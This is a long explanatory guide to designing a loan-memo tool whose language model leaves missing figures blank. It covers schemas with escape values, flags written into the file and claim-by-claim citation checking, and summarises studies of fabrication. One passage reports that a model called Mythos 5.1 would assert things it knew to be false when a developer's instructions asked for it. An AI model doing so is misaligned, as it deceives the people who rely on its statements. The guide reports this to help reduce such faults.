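| Test | Asking directly | Identifying, then verifying |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, which combines facts from two passages | 84.0% | 85.2% |
| MuSiQue-Full, which has longer chains of facts and some unanswerable questions | 59.5% | 72.1% |
| Questions on BBC articles | 63.9% | 78.8% |
| FaithEval, which requires the text to contain the exact answer | 78.1% | 57.6% |

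The poor result on FaithEval came from the third step, in which the larger model accepted reasonable inferences. For a question about when a chief executive would resign, for instance, it accepted "next year", while the benchmark required a precise date. After Jain and Garimella instructed it to accept only explicit statements, accuracy on FaithEval rose to 90.2%. A bank would want this strict setting for amounts and dates, but the lenient one is probably fine for a line such as "nature of the business".

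Even an accurate check can produce many *false flags*, meaning flags on information that was present. Suppose the memo has 40 lines, two of them with real gaps, and the check is right 85% of the time for both kinds of line. On average, it will find 1.7 of the two gaps and wrongly flag 5.7 of the other 38 lines, so about three flags in four would be wrong. This is another reason to leave the list of inputs to ordinary software and use the model-based check only for the few lines that require interpreting the text.

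### Writing the gap into the file

When the software does find that something is missing, it can add this to the file before the model reads it. Jain and Garimella mention a benchmark called AbsenceBench, on which models were good at recalling surprising information but struggled to notice clear omissions. A written marker turns the omission into text that the model can read. For Brennock, it might look like this:

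> **The 2025 cash-flow statement was not supplied.** Software searched the 2025 accounts for "cash flow" and "cash generated from operations" and found neither phrase. The 2024 statement is in the file, but it does not cover 2025.

The last sentence is there because the 2024 figure is the one the model is most likely to substitute. The same software can write the year beside every amount as it converts the accounts to text, so that the model receives "bank debt, 31 December 2024: 640,000" instead of a number without its column heading.

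This should work well with Mohammadi's instruction, since the material then covers the missing item, if only by stating that it is absent. But a wrong marker could do real harm. If Brennock's accountant had called the statement "Movement in funds", the software would mark it as missing, and the model would very likely repeat the error in the memo. The marker therefore lists the search terms so that the loan officer can see how thorough the search was.

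### When the file or the request misleads

A model can obey an instruction to use only the file and still put the wrong figure in the memo. In 2026, Setiawan compared several instructions on small models and, according to Mohammadi, found that telling a model to abstain works well when the evidence is missing but not when it is misleading. Brennock's file contains plenty of misleading evidence about the 2025 cash flow, including the 2024 statement. A forecast in the management letter would also be misleading. Either would give the model a number from a genuine document, under a heading very like the one in the template.

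The user can also mislead the model. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, took school maths problems and added an invented premise to each question. Some premises were useless for the calculation, and others supplied a number. In a problem about someone called Jones, the useless premise was that Jones was born in Ohio. The model was asked for the total in dollars and replied that the problem contained no financial information. When the premise was that Jones sold each item for $3, the same model multiplied 14 by 3 and answered 42, without mentioning that the price was not in the original problem.

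The pattern held for all four models Madiraju tested. With a usable premise, they were 8 to 30 percentage points less likely to state that the question couldn't be answered, and 9 to 37 points more likely to give an answer. The largest model, with 26 billion parameters, objected to 91% of the useless premises about people named in the problem and 79% of the usable ones. Within each model family, larger models showed a smaller difference, but it never disappeared. All four are far smaller than leading models, so the percentages may not apply to those models.

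There is a good case that the models did nothing wrong. Nobody had told them to reject premises in the question, and accepting what someone tells you is normal in conversation. The loan officer would want the tool to use a cash-flow figure that Brennock's accountant had given her by phone. Madiraju makes this point himself, and claims only that a model's checking depends heavily on whether it has material to work with.

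In a related test with a reading passage, some models wrote that the passage stated the invented premise. This is harder to defend, because it presents a user's remark as a documented fact. If the loan officer asked, "Given operating cash flow of about 400,000, can Brennock afford this loan?", a model making the same mistake would put 400,000 in the memo and cite the accounts as its source.

Wrong numbers can also come from an earlier stage of the tool's own work. Madiraju either deleted a value from the middle of a worked calculation or replaced it with a wrong one. One small model reached the correct answer 78% of the time after the deletion but only 23% of the time after the replacement, and it flagged only about a third of the wrong values. If a tool summarises the accounts and then writes the memo from that summary, a blank in the summary would do less harm than a wrong figure.

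Instructing a model to classify each question before answering it can make its responses worse, even though the instruction sounds sensible. When Madiraju had a small model label questions as ones to answer, ask about or reject, its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 61% to 39%, and the share of contradictory questions it correctly rejected fell from 30% to 5%. This was one prompt on one model, so another version might work.

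### An instruction for the Brennock memo

The bank's instruction could read:

> Take every figure and statement in the memo from the documents in the file. If the documents lack the information for a line, leave it blank and name what is missing. Do not fill the line from general knowledge or from another year. Keep words such as "most", "about" and "expected" when the source uses them. If you use a figure from the loan officer's request that no document confirms, label it "from request, not in file". You may calculate a figure from others in the file if you show the working.

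Mohammadi's pilot supports the parts about using only the documents and admitting gaps. The other parts are reasonable responses to the other faults, but they have less evidence behind them. Madiraju ranks an explicit instruction to stick to the source among the most important things to test next against invented premises. Mohammadi's pilot had such an instruction, but its questions contained no invented premises. The bank could start with the two supported parts and add the others one at a time, keeping each only if it improves the drafts.

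Other instructions may conflict with the instruction to withhold. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 more willing than recent Claude models to assert things it knew to be false when a developer's instructions called for this and the harm seemed low. The designer should also remove conflicting wording, such as "all fields must be completed", from the template.

### The cost of needless blanks

A model that withholds more will sometimes leave a line blank when the answer is in the file. In the pilot, the instruction raised the share of covered parts that Llama left unanswered from 1% to 7%. A typical memo has many more answerable lines than gaps, so even a small increase adds up. In a memo with 38 answerable lines, 6 percentage points means about 2.3 more needless blanks. If the loan officer takes 5 minutes to find and enter each missing answer, the instruction adds about 11 minutes of work per memo.

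In return, the share of gaps that Llama filled fell from 90% to 6%. In a memo with two gaps, this prevents about 1.7 unsupported entries, so the instruction saves time overall if each such entry would have wasted more than about 7 minutes. An invented founding year for Brennock might not waste that much time, but an invented cash flow could cost the bank thousands. With Haiku, the instruction caused no needless blanks, so there was no tradeoff.

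The 5-minute figure applies only if the loan officer knows that the answer is in the file. If the memo states "2025 bank debt not in file" when the figure is on the balance sheet, she may believe it and email Brennock's accountant, who will wonder why the bank hasn't read the accounts. The statement is an unsupported claim, and it is harder to spot than most because people tend to trust a report that information is missing. The tool should search the file again for the missing item before printing such a line, as in the third step of Jain and Garimella's method.

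## Building forms that can stay empty

The instruction to leave gaps blank works only if the tool can do so. The bank's software requires Brennock's memo as a form with a named field for each line, rather than as free text, so that it can place the figures in the template and pass them to other systems. If the cash-flow field accepts only a number, the model has no permitted way to report that the statement is missing.

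### How software makes a model fill in a form

Developers call this *structured output*. The designer writes a *schema*, which lists the form's fields and the rules for each. The rules set the type of entry, such as a number or text, and mark some fields as required. A fixed-choice field accepts only entries from a list, such as "strong", "adequate" or "weak" for Brennock's ability to repay. The model returns the completed form, usually in a format called JSON:

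```json
{
  "bank_debt_2025": 810000,
  "operating_cash_flow_2025": 412000,
  "ability_to_repay": "strong"
}
```

The designer can put the schema in the prompt and rely on the model to follow it, or have software enforce it. Each time the model chooses its next word fragment, the software removes every candidate that would break the schema. So when the model reaches "ability_to_repay", it can only write one of the three permitted entries. According to Anthropic's developer page *Structured outputs*, this guarantees that the output has the right types and all the required fields.

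Schema compliance doesn't guarantee that the entries are true. 412,000 would pass as a valid number even if it were wrong. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) reports that even models with over 97% schema compliance got 17% to 31% of values wrong. In *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows*, Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2026) also found many valid forms that failed automated checks of their content.

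In a schema, "required" means only that the field must appear. If the designer allows it, the entry can still be *null*, the JSON term for no value. This matters because some systems don't let the model omit a field. When OpenAI introduced strict schemas in 2024, the programmer Simon Willison noted that developers had to list every field as required. *Prober.ai* (2026) describes a tool that questions students about their essays and works within this limit. Its fields for quotations are required but can be null, so the model doesn't have to supply a quotation.

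An *escape value* is a permitted entry that lets the tool leave a field empty. It can be null or one of the listed choices. In *ClaimDB* (2026), for example, a model that checks a claim against a database can choose "not enough information" instead of a verdict for or against the claim.

*Optional Fields*, by the software company dottxt, warns that models invent values when every field is required, and that later software can't rely on anything when every field is optional. It recommends requiring only the fields that an application can't function without. This doesn't work for Brennock, because the bank can't decide without the operating cash flow, which the file doesn't contain. The designer should require every field to appear but allow any of them to be empty.

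### The same question in three formats

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, tested what models do when a form has no escape values. The inputs were 40 constructed social-media posts with counts of likes and replies, but without the text of any reply. One post had 12,400 likes and 870 replies. Thirteen models had to describe how people had reacted, in one of three formats:

- two to four sentences of prose
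- a form in which every field accepted an escape value
- a form with no escape values, which required a sentiment from a fixed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative reaction

Any description of the reaction counted as a fabrication, because the models had seen no replies. Ordinary code scored the forms and a language model graded the prose. Each model did 40 trials per format, except Claude Opus 4.8, which did 53 with each form.

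| Model | Fabricated in prose | Form with escape values | Form without |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% (refused 39 of 53) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% (refused all 40) |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Phi-4 14B | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |
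| Mistral 7B | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3.5 2B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 could evidently detect that the replies were missing, since it almost always reported this when the format allowed it. When the format had no escape value, it invented a reaction all 40 times.

Ten of the thirteen models fabricated 100% of the time on the form without escape values. These were GPT-5.5 and all nine open-weight models, which anyone can download. Usman concludes that the form itself causes fabrication. That is convincing for GPT-5.5, but six of the nine open-weight models already fabricated in at least 92% of their prose answers, so the form could hardly make them worse. When the form included escape values, eight of the nine open-weight models still fabricated at least 92% of the time, and only Gemma 4 26B used the escape values fairly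 often.

Usman repeated the test on GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models with 20 support tickets about phone calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 again fabricated in 0%, 0% and 100% of trials. The Claude models never did, though Sonnet had earlier invented the reaction to a post 90% of the time. A bank therefore can't assume that a model will behave well on one form because it did on another. When the tickets included a transcript, all four models completed every required field correctly, so general caution doesn't explain the refusals.

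### Why fixed choices are worse than text

On the tickets without a transcript, how often GPT-5.5 fabricated an answer depended heavily on the field. It chose a customer sentiment in all 20 trials, for example "frustrated" for a high-priority ticket with three earlier contacts. It invented complaints in 3 of 20 trials and a customer quotation in none, writing "no quote available" instead. The model could write a disclaimer like this in a text field, but it had to choose the sentiment from a fixed list.

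The comparison is imperfect because inventing a customer's exact words is also more blatant than guessing a mood. Weaker models invented text as readily as anything else. But adding a choice to a list takes almost no work, so the designer hardly needs better evidence to justify it.

In Brennock's memo, the worst field is probably "ability to repay". If it accepts only "strong", "adequate" or "weak", the model has to judge the loan even when the cash-flow statement is missing. The list needs a fourth entry, "cannot assess". Number fields have no room for a disclaimer either, although *PhantomFill* didn't test any.

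### Instructions and enforcement don't fix the form

Usman also told six models not to infer sentiment and to say when there was no reaction data. In an earlier version of the task, this instruction had cut fabrication in prose from 39% to 4%. On the form without escape values, it made no difference for GPT-5.5, both Gemma models and Llama 3.1 8B. Phi-4's fabrication rate fell from 100% to 0% because it returned null throughout, and Opus already fabricated rarely. These results are rough, with only ten trials per model, but they suggest that an instruction that works well in prose could lose its benefit when a bank switches to a form.

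In another test, software forced five open-weight models to follow the schema, so they could not refuse by writing prose. They fabricated in 98% to 100% of trials without escape values and in 100% with them. They returned "insufficient evidence" 12 times for the level of controversy, but never returned an escape value for the sentiment, the themes or the representative reaction.

Usman infers that the models detect the escape value but don't use it when that would mean not giving an answer. The evidence for this is thin because nine of the 12 cases came from one model and the other three from a second. The result does at least show that a model may leave an escape value unused even when the schema permits it.

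### When a model refuses by breaking the form

Haiku reached 0% by writing an explanation in prose where the software expected a form, which most software would treat as a crash. On the tickets, Opus instead returned a small JSON object with the status "insufficient_data" and a reason. This didn't match the schema, but software could at least read it. Only GPT-5.5 with escape values neither fabricated anything nor broke the form.

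For a loan, a crash is better than an invented figure because somebody will notice the crash. The danger is software that retries after a crash. On the posts, Opus refused in 39 of 53 trials and fabricated in about 7, which leaves about 7 honest answers in JSON. If the software retried until it received JSON, and Opus behaved the same way each time, about half of the accepted answers would be fabrications, compared with 13% of first attempts.

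### How far to trust the result

*PhantomFill* has one author and uses constructed inputs. Newer models have replaced the leading ones it tested. Usman accessed those models through their makers' command-line tools, which may add hidden instructions. No direct replication appears to exist.

The closest study, *Padding to k* (Barali and Paudel, 2026), was preregistered and tested how eight open-weight models fill lists with a minimum length, using 558 real documents. One email contained a single request, but the schema specified at least three. Qwen3.5-9B returned the request, another sentence from the email, and "Thanks, Alan".

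When documents held fewer items than the minimum, the models' lists were too long in these shares of cases:

| Schema | Lists with too many entries |
|---|---|
| No minimum | 34.5% |
| Minimum shown in the prompt | 55.4% |
| Minimum enforced by software | 90.1% |
| Minimum enforced, with "N/A" allowed | 51.0% |

Most of the extra entries were real text from the document, and about half of all extra entries would pass a check for whether they appear in the source.

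Like Usman's results, these suggest that a form pressures models to fill it in, but here escape values worked better. When documents contained no true items, enforcing a minimum of one entry led to at least one false entry in 82.4% of outputs. Allowing "N/A" cut this to 30.0%, slightly below the rate with no minimum. The escape value may have worked better because Barali and Paudel also told the models to use "N/A" when information was unavailable, or because some of their models were larger than those in Usman's enforcement test. The two smallest models were tested in both studies and barely used the escape value in either.

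Barali and Paudel also tested what happens when software sends a short list back to the model with the error message. For Qwen3.5-9B, the share of these lists with too many entries rose from 10.0% to 69.0%. Kimi K3 started at 14.0% and reached 78.3%. Telling the models that fewer items were fine removed, on average, the effect of showing them a minimum, but they then missed 24.3% of the true items, compared with 17.0% when the schema had no minimum. For Brennock's memo, replacing "name at least three major customers" with "name the major customers in the file" is simpler.

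No closed model took part, so GPT-5.5's jump from 0% to 100% still rests on Usman's work alone.

### Present, empty and absent

A field can hold a value, be explicitly empty (null), or be absent from the output. An absent field is ambiguous. Price, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *HUGO-CS*, used a language model to extract data on 144 features from papers about spraying metal powder. When the model omitted a field, they couldn't tell whether the paper lacked the information or the model had missed it. They filled in some omissions by rule and sent other cases to people.

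Two unrelated benchmarks from 2026, both named *ExtractBench*, treat absence differently. The one from Contextual AI (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) keeps the three states separate. It counts an omission when the document has a value but the model leaves out the field, and a hallucination when the correct entry is null but the model supplies a value.

*ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) comes from LlamaIndex, a company that sells extraction software. It scores a field missing from the output as if it were null. Either earns credit when the field is blank in the document. It counts as an error to fill in a field that the document leaves blank, or to return null or omit the field when the document has a value.

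Under this second method, a wrong figure is penalized no more than a null when the document contains a figure. A tool that can't quite read a smudged number therefore scores better by guessing, as on the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, unless the field is more likely to be blank. A bank would want the null, so it shouldn't choose an extraction tool on such a score without also checking how often the tool fills in blank fields.

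Yes/no fields also need a value for missing information. Zhang and colleagues generally count an unmarked checkbox as "false" if its page is in the file and null if the page is missing. Similarly, the managing director's entry should be "no previous insolvencies" only if a document in the file confirms it, and "not known" otherwise.

### The cash-flow field, rebuilt

A bare null is honest but gives the loan officer little to act on. The designer can replace the single number with a group of four entries:

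- **Status** is "found", "not in file", "unreadable" or "unclear".
- **Value** is a number or null.
- **Source** names the document and page, or is null.
- **Reason** explains an empty value, or is null.

Status is itself a fixed-choice field, so it needs an "unclear" option. If the file held two versions of the statement with different totals, none of the other choices would fit.

Suppose that Brennock's accountant eventually sends the statement, which shows operating cash flow of 236,000. In another version of events, the scan has a smudge over the first digit. The completed field would look like this in each case:

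| Entry | Figure present | Figure missing | Figure illegible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | found | not in file | unreadable |
| Value | 236000 | null | null |
| Source | 2025 cash-flow statement, page 2 | null | 2025 cash-flow statement, page 2 |
| Reason | null | No 2025 cash-flow statement in file; request from Brennock's accountant | First digit smudged; the rest reads 36,000 |

The smudge matters because Brennock could cover the 190,000 in yearly repayments with 236,000 but not with 136,000. The loan officer can also see from the reason that she needs a better scan. If the statement were missing, she would have to ask for the document itself.

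Ordinary software should then check that the entries agree. "Found" requires a value and a source, and any other status requires a null value and a reason. If the check fails, the software can send the field to a person or ask the model again with a reminder that null is acceptable, though Barali and Paudel didn't test such a reminder. The status comes before the value as a precaution, because a model writes in order and might be more likely to choose "found" if it has already written a figure. There isn't much evidence that this order helps.

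A form with four entries for each of 40 lines has 160 entries, which may be too many. In Ferguson and colleagues' test, none of six models produced a valid form with 369 fields. Using the providers' enforcement cut the overall share of valid forms from 51% to 37%, partly because the providers rejected some schemas outright. Those models are now old, but Zhang and colleagues found that newer systems differed widely on forms with more than 150 fields. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 90.3% and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0%. The designer can avoid the problem by having the tool complete the memo one section at a time.

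### When later software fills the gap

Even when the model correctly returns null for a missing figure, the bank's own software can fill the gap before anyone reads the memo. Code that replaces empty numbers with zero would give Brennock an operating cash flow of 0, and the bank might reject a sound company. Code that substitutes the average for similar companies could lead the bank to approve an unsound one.

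Price and colleagues made such conversions as a routine part of cleaning their data. They set chemical elements that a paper didn't list to 0, replaced ranges with their averages, and reduced entries such as "at least 1%" to the bare number. The zeros make sense for an alloy because its ingredients must add up to 100%, and the researchers checked that they did, but cash flow has no comparable constraint. Averaging discards information, so the researchers also kept the original entries available.

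If Brennock's management letter forecast a cash flow of "150,000 to 400,000", software that stored the average would record 275,000. That could mislead readers because the average is well above the 190,000 in repayments, while the low end of the forecast is below it. The software should store both ends of the range and label them as a forecast. Any calculation that needs a missing figure should return an empty result and give the reason.

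A language model can cause similar damage if it rewrites the finished form as prose. Hoang's *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents* describes an AI travel agent that got times wrong, shortened names and dropped rows when it turned flight data into readable answers, with no error message. The bank can avoid this by having ordinary software copy the figures and the reasons into the template.

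### Auditing an existing form

The designer can check a form that is already in use with these steps:

1. For each field, write down the truthful entry if the file lacks the information. If the schema doesn't permit that entry, change it.
2. Start with fixed choices, yes/no fields and numbers. Add "cannot assess", "not known" or null, and tell the model when to use it.
3. Remove minimum lengths from lists unless every file is certain to contain enough items.
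4. Look at catch-all fields such as "other comments". Price and colleagues' model often filled these with repetition where people left them empty.
5. Search the software for rules that replace empty entries with zero, an average or last year's figure, and for automatic retries after an error.
6. Run the form on a complete file, then remove one document and run it again. The affected fields should become empty, keep their reasons all the way to the finished memo, and leave the other fields unchanged.

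## Linking claims to the documents behind them

The rebuilt cash-flow field has an entry for its source, but the model writes that entry too, and it can invent "management letter, page 1" as easily as the figure 412,000. The tool needs to record where each claim came from, called its *provenance*, and check that record against the documents.

### From a draft sentence to a checked claim

Suppose the draft memo contains this paragraph:

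> Brennock sells in Ireland and Britain, and its customers pay within 60 days. Bank debt was 640,000 at the end of 2025. The managing director has no previous insolvencies.

The tool first splits the paragraph into single claims. The grading instructions in *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) call for a split wherever two parts of a sentence could get different verdicts, and for keeping every date, quantity and negation. The paragraph's first sentence becomes two claims, for a total of four. The splitter should also copy the paragraph's exact words. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) does this because a paraphrase can correct a mistake without anyone noticing. If the splitter wrote "customers generally pay within 60 days", that version would pass the check while the faulty wording stayed in the memo.

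Next, the tool finds the passage relevant to each claim. Brennock's file is short enough to search in full, but in a large collection a failed search looks the same as a missing fact. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a question-answering system built on four clinical guidelines. A keyword search put the right section among its top five results for 72.5% of questions. A language model that chose from summaries of the sections found it for 91.9%, returning about four sections per question. The tool should search for the subject of a claim, not its value, because searching for "640,000" leads to the 2024 balance sheet, which seems to confirm the number.

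A second language model, called an *LLM judge* because it grades another model's output, then checks whether the passage supports the claim. The judge used by Zhang, Chen and colleagues rates each claim as fully supported, partly supported, not supported or contradicted. In *CLATTER* (2025), the judge breaks each claim into its smallest parts and finds the exact phrase that confirms each one. The claim fails if any part lacks support.

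| Claim | Passage in the file | Verdict | What the tool does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brennock sells in Ireland and Britain | Management letter: "We supply builders in Ireland and Britain" | Fully supported | Links the claim to the passage |
| Its customers pay within 60 days | Management letter: "Most customers pay within 60 days" | Partly supported | Softens it to "most customers", tests it again and links it |
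| Bank debt was 640,000 at the end of 2025 | 2025 balance sheet: 810,000 | Contradicted | Deletes the figure and fills the line again from the balance sheet |
| The managing director has no previous insolvencies | None | Not supported | Replaces it with a flag: "not known; no document in the file covers this" |

The tool should flag the last claim even if it happens to be true. This is hard for LLM judges. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a court appeal involved "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision gave only the number of the traffic law and never used those words. Models with background knowledge of what the law covers often marked the claim as supported.

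A search that finds nothing can be evidence too, if it covered the right records. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical AI on patient files, counts a valid empty result as a source the system has consulted. If the tool searched the insolvency register under the director's name, the memo could state "register searched on 4 December, no entries found" and link to the search.

### What each design catches

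The simplest design has the model write a citation with each sentence. Since the model generates the citation like any other text, it can cite a document that doesn't exist.

A tool can instead write first and attach sources afterwards. *C²-Cite* (2026) notes that this takes more computing because the work has two stages. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared the two approaches on four datasets and found a trade-off between how much of an answer has citations and how often those citations are right. The quality of the search mattered most in both. A tool that attaches sources afterwards can restrict itself to real documents, but it is looking for a source to fit a sentence it has already written, so it could easily match "customers pay within 60 days" to the letter's line about payment.

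A system can instead extract quotations first and write only from them. If ordinary software copies the passages, the model can't alter them in copying. It then writes the sentence about payment from a passage containing the words "Most customers", though it may still drop "most". Some indirect evidence suggests that working from original wording helps. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, studied research systems in which several models pass notes to one another. They replaced one model's notes with raw excerpts from the sources, and told the model that assembles the report not to use information without a citation. The share of claims with supporting citations rose by 5 percentage points, and the quality of the reports did not fall.

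Exact matching doesn't require a model. Software searches the cited document for the quoted words, and if they aren't there, the quotation is altered or invented. The software has to allow for small differences, such as curly quotation marks and line breaks, or it will reject accurate quotations. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) reports that in a small test on interviews with parents, 46.9% of GPT-5.4's quotations matched, or 59.4% when the software also ignored punctuation.

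Too much leniency defeats the purpose. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that compares scientific papers, scores a quotation as

2*M* / *T*

where *M* is the number of matching words and *T* is the total number of words in both texts. If the memo quoted Brennock's letter as "All customers pay within 60 days", five of the six words would match, for a score of 10/12, or 0.83. A tool that accepted anything above 0.8 would pass a quotation with its most important word changed. *OpenNovelty* does have a feature worth copying, which is that a judgment that one paper undercuts another's novelty is automatically downgraded if the software can't find the quotation behind it.

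Even strict matching can let a misleading quotation through. If a letter says "Most customers pay within 60 days", a quotation that leaves out "Most" will still match the text exactly. An ellipsis can hide a qualification in the same way. The designer can guard against this by requiring quotations to be whole sentences.

Only a human or machine judge can compare meanings. For each of 3,396 model-generated claims, Demir and Canbaz gave seven models the claim and the full text of the New York court decision it was about. The models recognised 97.8% of the supported claims, but wrongly accepted as supported 4.3% of the claims that the decision contradicted and 15.4% of those it didn't address. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, accepted 3.7% of the unaddressed claims, and the worst, Llama 3.3 70B, accepted 48.8%. The models correctly labelled 97% of a group of claims in which a condition had changed,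 for example from "admissible if" to "admissible regardless of". When a claim is strengthened more subtly, the change is harder to catch. In Mohammadi's pilot, a stronger grader found far more of these changes than the first grader had.

The designs compare roughly like this:

| Design | Invented source | Altered quotation | Real source, wrong meaning | Strengthening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation added after writing | Prevents it if the tool can link only to documents it has opened | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
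| Quotation extracted before writing | Prevents it | Prevents it if software copies the words | Makes it less likely | Makes it less likely |
| Exact matching | Catches it | Catches it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Second model as judge | Catches it only if the judge can look for the source | Catches most cases | Catches most cases | Catches blatant cases |

The bank can combine the last three. Matching costs almost nothing, so it should come before the judge.

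When the sources are outside the file, a judge needs to search for them. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted faults in excerpts from legal briefs and gave models access to a free database of court opinions. With this access, GPT-5 found 84.4% of the faults, including 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misrepresented rulings, but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers. Many page numbers are available only in paid databases.

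A source that the tool can't open may still be real. Liu and colleagues' test included 132 correct citations that a lookup in the free database didn't find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as false, and GPT-5, which more often looked elsewhere, flagged 25.0%. When a tool can't open a source, its flag should read "could not open this source".

### Two ways to count support

Two common measures are citation recall, the share of claims that have adequate support, and citation precision, the share of citations that support their claim. The two scores can differ widely.

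Suppose the draft paragraph about Brennock cited the letter for the first two claims, the 2025 balance sheet for the debt and nothing for the director. Only one of the four claims, the one about Ireland and Britain, has adequate support, so the share of supported claims is 25%. One of the three citations supports its claim, so the share of good citations is 33%. If the tool deleted the two bad citations and left the text alone, the share of good citations would rise to 100% while the share of supported claims stayed at 25%, so a company that publishes only the share of good citations can improve it by citing less.

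Both measures also depend on how much support counts as adequate. In Zhang, Chen and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 5's quotations at least partially supported 97.7% of its claims but fully supported only 37.1%.

### What recent audits found

In 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang audited generative search engines and found that citations fully supported about half of the sentences the engines generated. The products have changed a lot since then, but newer audits still find large gaps in citation support.

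*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes an audit of the AI answers at the top of Google's search results. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of research agents that cite web pages. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) covers agents that answer open biomedical questions.

| Audit | Sample | Grader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb | 4,876 claims in 1,609 Google AI Overviews | Oumi's own model, with a small check by hand | 67% of claims supported |
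| Onweller and colleagues | 14 models, 130 questions | An LLM judge, calibrated by hand on 50 to 100 verdicts | 39% to 77% of cited claims supported, for leading models |
| *OpenBioRQ* | 4,649 citations to real papers, from three models | An LLM judge | 37.4% of citations supported their claim, and another 46.7% partly did |
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | 14 models, 222 clinical questions | An LLM judge that agreed closely with two people on 70 cases | 13% to 78% of claims fully supported by exact quotations |

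The percentages aren't comparable, because the audits differ in what they count and how strictly. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) mentions an evaluation that put citation accuracy at 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. OpenAI's figure is just above Onweller and colleagues' range, and Claude's is far above it.

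About 91% of the AI Overviews contained the right answer, but only 39% were both right and fully supported. On 158 questions that Oumi could compare across versions, a newer Gemini model gave more right answers (94%, up from 89%) but fewer that were both right and fully supported (38%, down from 52%). Oumi sells tools for building such judges, and The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* quotes Google's reply that the study has "serious holes". Oumi compared each claim only with the text fragments that Google linked to, so it may have missed support elsewhere on the same page.

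In Onweller and colleagues' test, at least 94% of the leading models' links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic. Factual support was weaker, and more searching reduced it. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. These rates may somewhat understate support, because the test treated a citation at the end of a passage as the source for every uncited sentence before it.

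A claim that fails such a test may still have evidence behind it. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 recommended low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy, but its quotation recommended the aspirin without mentioning when to start. Zhang, Chen and colleagues then had a model search the sections that Opus 5 had read for the missing evidence. With that evidence added, the share of fully supported claims rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. Hirsch and colleagues found a similar pattern in Nvidia's AI-Q. The model that assembles its reports introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final versions. Roughly 31% of that model's errors were statements its material didn't support, and the rest were faults in the citations.

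This is another reason to search the file again before the tool flags or deletes anything. It also helps to tell the model at the start that its quotations must support every point in the sentence. Most models improved when Zhang, Chen and colleagues did this. Opus 5 also did better with shorter sentences. Its quotations fully supported 59% of its cited claims under 25 words and 28% of those with 35 or more.

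### Specialist tools for lawyers and doctors

The best-known audit of legal AI tools is *Hallucination-Free?*, a preregistered study by Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025). They found that research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw, hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. The products they tested date from 2024, and LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) calls the study outdated.

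Newer evidence on these products is mostly anecdotal. According to beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?*, in April 2026 a US appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes an October 2026 case in which someone admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) complained that the Westlaw and LexisNexis tools often cite real cases that don't support the stated principle. These cases show that the fault persists, but not how often it occurs.

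Vals AI's *VLAIR* tested ChatGPT and three smaller legal products on 200 legal questions and scored how well authorities supported the answers. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the legal products scored higher on this measure. Products sometimes flagged that they couldn't find the right documents, which is what a bank would want from its own tool.

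*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 149 doctors compared answers from the specialist tool OpenEvidence with answers from three general models. The doctors preferred OpenEvidence on every criterion, by the widest margin on the quality of its sources. But in the main comparison they saw the answers without citations, and doctors who rated the same pair agreed only slightly more than expected by chance on which answer was easier to verify. The results are encouraging for OpenEvidence's users, but they don't measure how often a cited paper supports the sentence that cites it.

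### What it costs to check every claim

Checking a memo against a small file is quick. If the Brennock memo has 60 claims and the judge takes three seconds over each, the check takes three minutes, or a few seconds if the tool sends all the claims at once. Zhang, Chen and colleagues took the majority of three verdicts for each claim, which triples the computing but needn't add much delay.

Open-ended searching takes far more steps. GPT-5 averaged 15.3 steps per legal excerpt, although a typical excerpt had only two citations. It reached its limit of 30 steps on 29.5% of the excerpts, and reaching the limit caused more than a third of the missed faults that Liu and colleagues examined.

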